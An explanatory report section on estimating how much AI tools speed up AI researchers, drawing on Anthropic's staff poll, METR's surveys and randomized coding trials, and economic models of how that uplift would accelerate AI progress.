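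Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), published nine days after the Mythos card, gave the missing details. Anthropic had informally polled staff on Slack, asking how much AI had increased their output over the past week compared with having no access to models. It told them a quick estimate was fine and asked people who hadn't made real use of Mythos Preview to skip the question. The 130 respondents chose from eight options: 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, and 20x or more. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does. For answers of 1x and 20x, the geometric mean is about 4.5x, while the ordinary average is 10.5x.

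The answer options limited what people could report. The lowest was 1x, so nobody could say that AI had slowed them down. Anthropic later gave the median as around 4x too, but 4x wasn't an option, so roughly half of the respondents must have chosen 3x or less and the other half 5x or more. With options this far apart, a small change in mood could have moved the result a lot.

Anthropic tried to exclude low-value work by telling staff to consider only core team projects they would have worked on with or without AI. It is hard to know how many applied this rule while making a quick estimate on Slack. The respondents were also volunteers judging a model that was new to them. People notice the chores a new model has sped up sooner than they notice which parts of the job now hold them back.

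Anthropic was very uncertain about the number. It did not expect quick reactions to such a question to be reliable, especially since staff had often moved to different kinds of work as the models improved. It thought the poll was better for tracking changes over time. In June, Anthropic said it expected the true uplift in March had been "somewhat lower" than 4x, but still found the overall claim plausible. It believed that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

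"Somewhat lower" could mean 3.5x or 2x. Kwa discounts the poll because it relies on self-reports, but thinks such a high answer suggests that AI was helping with more than code. If so, Kwa's estimate of 2.5x from coding agents alone may be too low. Greenblatt's estimate suggests the opposite. The poll is at most a weak reason to favor the upper part of the 1.5x to 3x range that the code counts suggested, given how Anthropic ran it.

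### Speed, output and value

Part of this disagreement comes from what people think they are estimating. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about both speed and value. For speed, it asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked how much more they were contributing with AI, as they, their team or their leaders would judge it. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on which of three ways METR asked the question.

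AI can speed up people's tasks by more than it increases the value of their work, because it changes which tasks they do. METR gives the example of someone who uses AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If they spend four hours of a 40-hour week on it, and AI doesn't help with anything else, the week's tasks would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so AI has made them 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, they would never have spent three weeks on the website. If it is worth as much to their project as eight hours of their normal work, they have done the equivalent of 36 + 8 = 44 hours of normal work in 40 hours, so AI has made their work 1.1 times as valuable.

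| Question about the same week | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much longer would the tasks you did have taken without AI? | 3.9 times (156 hours against 40) |
| How much faster does AI make the tasks you would have done anyway? | 1 time (no change) |
| How much longer would equally valuable work have taken without AI? | 1.1 times (44 hours against 40) |

Someone asked about output could give any of these answers. They might count an extra website by the labor it would have needed without AI or by what it was worth. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys have tended to think of the tasks they do now, as in the first row, and so have given estimates that are too high. The March poll's wording pointed respondents to the second row.

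If people choose their tasks sensibly, the value figure should fall between the other two. They could have used AI to do their old tasks faster, so they should switch to new ones only if those are worth more. They didn't do the new tasks before AI because those tasks weren't worth the time they would have taken without it. The value question is therefore the closest of the three to researcher uplift.

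METR's results also suggest that people find it hard to answer questions about value consistently. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of them, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. These questions correspond to Greenblatt's serial and parallel notions, applied to one person. METR expected higher numbers for copies but found no clear difference. It also asked what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI. The answers should have been roughly the inverse of the months answers, but the two differed by a meaningful amount.

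METR also used the same wording to ask about different dates. The median respondent recalled a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025, estimated 2x for March 2026 and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents expected AI to keep becoming more useful, but by less than it had over the previous year. These figures are not a measured trend, because the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a forecast.

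Time savings can be very large even when people report modest gains in value. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI judge read 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven METR staff produced in January 2026. It estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, which it believes was substantially lower.

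### Who gives the high answers

In the survey of 349 workers, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about METR's earlier research on the gap between how much people think AI speeds them up and how much it does. METR weakly favors the view that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. People who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains. AI may help them more, or enthusiasts may both use AI more and rate it more highly.

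METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others' claims because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew of current agents. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. Extreme answers have less effect on the medians, but METR thinks that ordinary respondents might also have given lower numbers if they had thought longer.

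The sample had other weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, but the rate was much higher among METR's own staff and their contacts. Academics and PhD students made up 37% of the sample. METR recruited mostly through the code-sharing site GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its own networks, so the survey's medians may not apply to researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI. Those researchers may gain more because they have better models and more practice with them, or less if their code is harder for AI to work on.

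### What a good survey would ask

METR mainly advises AI companies to define the question carefully and to ask about value. A company could use METR's question about months almost unchanged, asking researchers how long they would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. A researcher who had built a dashboard would then have to consider how valuable it was. To ask about the whole company, it could use Greenblatt's definition of serial labor acceleration.

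METR suggests putting such questions to managers or to people who study productivity within the company, because they are closer to decisions about AI spending. Greenblatt would most like to hear from employees who understand the different notions of uplift in detail and are interested in AI forecasting, even if they aren't a representative sample. These employees may, however, already have strong views about the answer. Greenblatt would also prefer an outside organization to run the interviews, ideally in the same way at every company. After its 2025 survey, Anthropic recommended making answers anonymous.

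Discussing a question with respondents may affect their answers as much as its wording does. Along with the Slack poll, Anthropic asked 18 employees about the strengths and weaknesses of Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

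METR also wants to question the same people repeatedly, to compare the gains they predict with those they later report. In METR's survey, the median respondent claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit from their employees' AI tools. It suggests asking employers what they would pay, and giving the answers real consequences by taking the tools away from some respondents for a month.

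A survey could also start by having researchers list the tasks they did last week and mark the ones they would have skipped without AI. For each marked task, they would say what they would have done with the time instead and which was worth more to the project.

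## What have randomized trials of AI coding tools found?

Survey respondents have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which people or which tasks go without AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that this lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the AI rather than to differences that existed beforehand.

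Ordinary workplace data can't reliably isolate the effect of AI tools. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a field study at Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues linked the adoption of coding agents to a lasting rise in the number of changes developers merged. But the developers who adopted agents may have differed from the others, or may have recently started projects that suited the tools. Comparing tasks within one person's week is no more reliable, because people give AI the tasks it does well. Randomized trials avoid these problems by letting chance decide who can use AI, or on which tasks.

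Researchers can randomize people, so that some use AI and others don't, or randomize tasks, so that each person does some with AI and some without. Programmers differ so much in speed that randomizing people requires a large group. Randomizing tasks can work with a small group because it compares each programmer with themselves. Both designs cover only the work that people are willing to do without AI, which was a minor limitation in early 2025 but had become a serious one by the end of the year.

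### Early gains on small tasks and in large companies

The first trials tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as a programmer typed. Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished about 56% faster. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Among the 4,867 developers, those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). The gains went mostly to junior staff, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports little or no measurable speedup for senior developers who knew their codebase.

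Building the web server was a small, standard exercise, and AI models had probably seen many like it in training. The company experiments used real work but measured output by the number of finished pieces, which people can raise by splitting the same work into smaller ones.

Results also seem to depend strongly on a study's setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 productivity studies from 2022 to 2025, ten of them randomized. Each effect is the difference between average results with and without AI, divided by the typical spread of individual results. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each group contained only a few studies, and most used tools that are now several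 generations old.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested 16 expert developers on their own work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for contributions.

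Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any likely to take more than two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. They earned $150 an hour. In total, the developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

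Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not inflate the result by changing how they divided up their work. The team estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, which adjusts for difficulty, and ε is the remaining variation. The ratio of time with AI allowed to time without it, e^β, is estimated at 1.19, meaning tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Comparing average times without adjusting for difficulty gives a 34% increase, because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder.

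Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they took about 119 minutes with it and believed they had taken 80. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would be long, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

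This gap of about 40 percentage points is the best reason to distrust the surveys. The developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (119 divided by 80). If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor in the Slack poll, their 4x would become about 2.7x. Nobody knows whether the factor is similar for people using newer tools. METR knows of no other study that collected both self-reports and experimental results on the same measure from the same people.

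### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. One was that the developers knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less to add. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. Another was that the projects were big and complicated. Much of the relevant knowledge, such as which odd-looking line keeps an old feature working, was also in the developers' heads. Finally, the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code.

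The fifth factor was the developers' optimism about AI. They could have stopped using it whenever it slowed them down, but they didn't notice the slowdown. Screen recordings show that with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle slightly more often.

Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a project that reimplements much of a web browser, took part in the trial and later described the experience. When Denicola asked the agent for large numbers of tests, its code didn't follow conventions visible in neighboring files, so Denicola had to check every batch. Gemini kept adding a constant that isn't in the official web standard and generated arguments for keeping it. Denicola found repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to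 do everything became a kind of game, but doesn't think they went faster. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they may have valued the ease of working with it even if it slowed them down.

The slowdown doesn't seem to come from timing errors or from tasks that developers abandoned. On the same tasks, it was 25% when measured from screen recordings and 24% when measured from self-reports. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, it was 21%. But the study had only 16 developers and its confidence interval begins at 2%, so the true effect could have been quite small.

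### Inexperienced users or old models?

Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had used Cursor and those who hadn't, and dropping each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. Both results weigh against the common objection that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Denicola had little experience with agents because Google, Denicola's employer, barred staff from using most outside coding tools at work, but Denicola found agents easy to learn and doubted that inexperience explained much of the slowdown.

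One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had actually had over 100 hours of experience before the trial. That developer had been slower with AI, and including them brings the experienced group's average speedup to about zero. Two developers are too few to settle whether experienced users are faster with AI. The trial also can't show what happens after a year of daily use, which many employees of AI companies now have.

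The objection that the trial used old models is a good reason not to assume its result holds today, but it isn't a flaw in the trial. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, when Claude Code had only just been released as a preview, and they mainly used models that were among the best available. Becker and colleagues expected better models to help more. In early tests on some of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests. A slowdown in early 2025 is therefore compatible with large gains a year later.

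### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. The two groups contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 codebases. METR (2026) published the estimates in February. In the table, a negative change means that tasks took less time when developers could use AI.

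| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The estimate changed from +19% to −18%, but those two intervals overlap slightly, and six of the original developers are missing from the second group. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to social media posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR calls the data an unreliable signal.

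### The missing developers and tasks

The main problem was that more developers than before refused to join a trial because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. These developers expected to gain the most from AI, so their absence probably made the measured speedup too small. Their refusal doesn't prove that AI made them faster, because most developers in the first trial also liked a tool that had slowed them down.

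Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks also biases the estimated speedup downward, and a few of them can matter a lot. Suppose they would fill a fifth of a developer's working time without AI, and that AI makes them ten times faster and cuts the time for everything else by 6%. AI then cuts the time for the whole workload by about 23%, a speedup of 1.3x, but a trial without those tasks would find a speedup of 1.06x.

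METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Lower pay gives people less reason to accept working without AI, so it probably drove away more of those who expected large gains and pushed the estimate further down. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and the pay cut a secondary one.

Some developers failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the ones they finished made working without AI look faster than it was.

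Running several agents at once made the time measurements unreliable, and the error could go either way. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. Counting the whole wait as time spent on the first task makes AI-assisted work look slower than it is, while counting only the minutes spent typing instructions, and not the effort of switching between tasks, makes it look faster.

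Two further problems could bias the results, but the direction is unclear. Some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. Some also chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents, and saving time on those tasks is not the same as producing more value.

METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considers the trial very weak evidence about how much faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, describing the new data as a sign that recent models cause "material acceleration".

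In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst who writes as TFD tried to estimate the size of the bias. TFD found that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 25% for the developer who gained most. When TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the high end of those observed, the estimated reduction rose to 20%, a speedup of 1.25x. TFD chose assumptions that favored a large speedup, but the estimate could still be too low if developers kept nearly all tasks with much larger savings out of the data, such as a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without.

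METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks itself. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, which would stop them from holding back particular tasks but might lead even more of them to refuse to join. Cost is a growing obstacle. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 20 hours by hand costs $3,000 to include in the group without AI, compared with about $300 for a typical task in the first trial.

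### Estimating the time from transcripts

Amy Deng of METR tried a cheaper method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. The study, of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff, gave time savings of 1.5x to 13x. GPT-4o summarized what the agent had done, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work, with instructions to exclude failed work and time spent setting up agents. Deng measured the time people actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Each period counted once, even if they were using several agents. The savings factor is GPT-5's estimate divided by the time people actually spent.

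Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 made by staff. GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and usually too high. That is accurate enough to tell a saving of 2x from one of 20x, but not 2x from 3x. One person, with a savings factor of about 11.6, accounts for most of the range, while the other six had factors between 2.1 and 6.3. That person ran an average of more than two main agents at a time and often kept ten or more terminal sessions open.

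METR gives several reasons why even an individual's own savings factor is only an upper bound on their productivity gain. The transcripts contain only work that people chose to give to Claude Code. Someone who is four times as fast during four hours of coding, and no faster during four hours of meetings, is 2.5 times as fast over the day. Some of the work would also not have been worth doing without AI. In one sample of eight code changes, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. In the most extreme transcript, which had a savings factor of 196, a staff member typed two messages asking Claude to evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken a person 13 hours, which few people would have spent on it. GPT-5 also based its estimates on a general software engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialize in and would have finished sooner.

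An example in a separate METR note (2026) shows how far such a factor can be from the gain in value. An engineer splits the day evenly between writing documents and code, and AI then makes the coding five times faster. Transcripts would show a factor of 5 because they contain only the coding. The engineer could do the old mix of work 1.67 times as fast. If documents and code are both needed but can partly substitute for each other, the value of the engineer's work rises to about 2.24 times its earlier level.

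Epoch AI has since applied a version of Deng's method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each merged change would have taken by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed had more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% figure is based on only about 100 such days, and the three models' estimates often differed by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound.

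### Newer trials

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, June 2026) reports the trial closest to AI research. It tested how much an agent helps people reproduce published results, which means getting another researcher's code to run and checking that it gives the reported numbers. Five members of the research team worked on 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They made 25 attempts with OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, and 25 with ordinary web search but no generative AI. The team randomly assigned which papers each person attempted and whether they had the agent.

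Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long as attempts with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the attempts without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with it did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, it did all the work after a person had started it. The researchers could have done something else in the meantime, so the saving in human effort may be larger than the saving in time.

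The result is weak evidence for a general conclusion because it comes from only five people, who were testing their own hypothesis, and the team did not verify that the reproductions were correct. The task also suits an agent well. The researchers didn't know the code, whereas METR's developers knew theirs, and the agent had a specific number to aim for. If a researcher spent a fifth of the week on work like this and AI helped with nothing else, a 2.11-fold speedup on it would make them about 1.12 times as fast overall.

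Two other trials suggest that people can learn less when they code with AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent built a small game faster and more accurately but understood their code less well. When they had to extend the game without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 developers completed a task that required learning something new. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), AI gave no significant time saving, and the developers who had used it scored 17% lower on a later test without it. These results matter most when no agent is available, or when the agent makes a mistake that only someone who understands the code would notice.

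### From open-source maintenance to AI research

Most differences between AI researchers and the developers in METR's trial suggest that the researchers would gain more from AI tools. They write many short scripts and experiments from scratch, and this code doesn't have to meet the standards of a ten-year-old public project. Becker and colleagues said their result was consistent with substantial speedups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

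Part of AI researchers' work does resemble the work in the trial. The code that trains a leading model is large, and the people who maintain it know it well. A subtle mistake in it can waste a lot of computing power. But METR's trials left out most of what researchers do besides coding, such as deciding which experiments to run.

Timing is a bigger limitation than any of these. METR's latest trial data come from late 2025, before most of the growth in Anthropic's code output, so the trials can't confirm or refute the 1.5x to 3x uplift that the code counts suggest for the second quarter of 2026. But they make it hard to believe that AI greatly sped up experts working on mature code before mid-2025, even if those experts felt faster at the time.

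## If researchers work faster, how much faster should AI improve?

Estimates based on code counts put researcher uplift at Anthropic between about 1.5x and 3x in the second quarter of 2026, and the company's staff poll put it at 4x. If those figures are roughly right, AI capabilities should improve faster than their earlier trend, but the speedup should be much smaller than the uplift, because working faster doesn't give researchers larger training runs or more compute for experiments.

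### From uplift to the trend line

Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a simple formula for the effect of experiment compute:

research speedup = U^0.55 × E^0.45

U is researcher uplift, and E is experiment compute relative to what researchers would have had anyway. The exponents add up to 1, so if researchers worked four times as fast and had four times the compute, research would go four times as fast. If only the researchers speed up, E stays at 1 and research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast.

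Greenblatt guesses that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the other third from larger training runs. Faster research speeds up only the algorithms:

overall progress speedup = 2/3 × research speedup + 1/3

An uplift of 4x would make AI progress about 1.76 times as fast (2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3). The new doubling time is the old one divided by this number. Seven months is a reasonable value for the old doubling time because Kwa, West and their co-authors measured it on models released up to early 2025, when AI was probably giving researchers little help.

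| Researcher uplift | Research speedup | Overall progress speedup | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt's estimate in April 2026) | 1.27 | 1.18 | 5.9 months |
| 2x | 1.46 | 1.31 | 5.3 months |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff poll) | 2.14 | 1.76 | 4.0 months |

In spring 2026, Todd used similar arithmetic in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* to judge whether AI help could explain Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. An uplift of 1.6x makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Tripling the pace would take an uplift of more than 12x under Greenblatt's formula. Todd therefore thought the result was more likely to be a fluke or to have come from an unusually large training run.

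Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds any labor exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the new doubling time for each.

| Researcher uplift | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 6.4 months | 5.9 months | 5.6 months |
| 2x | 6.1 months | 5.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 4x | 5.2 months | 4.0 months | 3.3 months |

The choice of exponent changes the doubling time by less than a month at an uplift of 1.55x and by almost two months at 4x. Every value in the 1.55x row is within the margin of error of the original seven-month trend.

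### Are the exponent and the two-thirds share realistic?

Nobody has measured either number directly, but spending and growth rates offer a rough check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard economic result that if a company divides its budget to produce the most research, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. Otherwise the company could do more research by moving money from one input to another. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. With an exponent of one third, an uplift of 4x would speed up overall progress only 1.39 times, for a doubling time of five months.

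Labor's share of spending probably understates the effect of uplift, because making the same researchers faster is worth more than hiring additional ones. The exponent on uplift should therefore be higher than that share, and 0.55 may be about right.

Two-thirds looks a little high for research's share of progress. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. Most of the growth estimates they collect, for pretraining alone or for the whole process of building a model, are between 3x and 10x a year. Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010. Capability depends on efficiency multiplied by compute, so research's share of progress is the logarithm of efficiency's growth rate divided by the sum of the logarithms of both growth rates. This gives a share between 41% and 62%. If the true share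 is one half, a 4x uplift speeds up overall progress 1.57 times instead of 1.76, and the doubling time falls to about 4.5 months. But there is little public data on training compute since 2024, and research's share would be larger if training runs have been growing more slowly.

### Is computing power a bottleneck?

Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, so extra labor can always make up for some missing compute. Faster researchers might check their code more carefully before a run, test ideas on smaller models or stop failing experiments sooner. People who expect a compute bottleneck think these ways of saving compute will soon run out. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) describes researchers and chips as dependent on each other, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and chips are of little use without ideas to test.

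With the same weights as Greenblatt's formula, no extra experiment compute and an elasticity of substitution σ between labor and compute, the more general CES function gives

research speedup = [0.55 × U^(1−1/σ) + 0.45]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table converts the results to overall progress speedups, again with two thirds of progress coming from research.

| How well labor replaces compute | Uplift of 2x | Uplift of 4x | Uplift of 10x | Unlimited uplift |
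|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.65 | 1.81 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.70 | no limit |
| Well (σ = 2) | 1.34 | 1.94 | 3.53 | no limit |

At an uplift of 2x, the predictions are almost the same in every row except the top one, which is an extreme case, so a capability trend measured at that uplift could not settle the dispute. At 10x, the speedup in the bottom row is more than twice as large as when σ is 0.5. At a σ of 0.5, labor replaces compute so poorly that even infinitely fast researchers could not double the overall pace of progress.

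Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the CES function, using changes in the relative prices of labor and compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. One problem is that nobody knows whether researchers need larger experiments as training runs grow. If they do, the same number of chips can run fewer useful experiments each year.

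More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI help. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strong bottleneck views of some economists, who hold that faster labor makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. The argument depends on Davidson's belief that only labor has sped up, which Tadepalli questions. A company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more chips, and Tadepalli calculates that AI help accounts for less than half of the speedup once growth in research compute is included. If so, the doubling is much weaker evidence against a bottleneck.

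Davidson also thinks compute may become a bottleneck later, and has always found this the most plausible version of the bottleneck view. The table supports this caution, because a moderate elasticity has little effect until uplift is large. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

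AI help also uses compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips that run coding agents can't run experiments at the same time, so E in Greenblatt's formula could fall below 1 as uplift rises. OpenAI didn't say what the share was, and it may still be small if it started near zero.

Training compute could hold research back too. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, capability would be min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training runs grow. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing. If compute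 stopped growing, they might look for ways to get more out of small training runs.

An experiment inside a company could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, though they acknowledge this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either one alone, labor and compute would be hard to substitute for each other.

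### How much uplift would double the pace of progress?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI help is a plausible cause of the speedup. Estimates of the uplift this would take differ widely.

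If two thirds of progress comes from research, doubling the overall pace requires research to go 2.5 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, that takes an uplift of about 5.3x. Kwa's figure of 3.5x, from the same formula, is the uplift needed to double the speed of research alone. Kwa thinks reaching 3.5x would require AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, estimates that research would have to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. Cotra weights labor and experiment compute equally, so the uplift needed is the square of the research speedup, or 4x to 9x. Greenblatt understands the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, to require about 8x.

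Anthropic's estimate of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress is far higher. Its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview put it at roughly ten times the uplift the company was observing. If that was the 4x from its staff poll, the required uplift would be about 40x. Under Greenblatt's formula, 40x would speed up overall progress 5.4 times.

| Estimate | Uplift needed to double overall progress | Exponent on labor, if research supplies two thirds of progress |
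|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5.3x | 0.55 |
| AI Futures Project | about 8x | 0.44 |
| Anthropic, if it was observing 4x | about 40x | 0.25 |
| Anthropic, if it was really observing 1.5x | about 15x | 0.34 |

An exponent of 0.25 is below the range that Greenblatt finds plausible, and Greenblatt is very skeptical of the 40x figure. But the poll may have measured something other than researcher uplift. If true uplift was closer to 1.5x, ten times that would be 15x, which implies an exponent within Greenblatt's range. Much of the apparent disagreement about compute may therefore be about what the staff's 4x meant. Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell.

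These assumptions strongly affect forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model had. A significant part of the difference came from smaller predicted speedups before full automation.

### Why a single jump in uplift fades

Greenblatt's formula gives the speed of research at a single moment, and he deliberately leaves out diminishing returns. These matter a great deal over months or years, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

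Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and R is research effort, which here combines people, AI and experiment compute. λ measures how much discovery speeds up when research effort increases, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more research effort just to keep growth steady.

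AI appears to follow the same pattern. Staff numbers and computing power have both roughly tripled each year, and so has algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort to get a "return to research" of about 1. With a return of 1, permanently doubling research effort eventually makes algorithmic efficiency twice what it would have been, after which efficiency grows at its old rate again.

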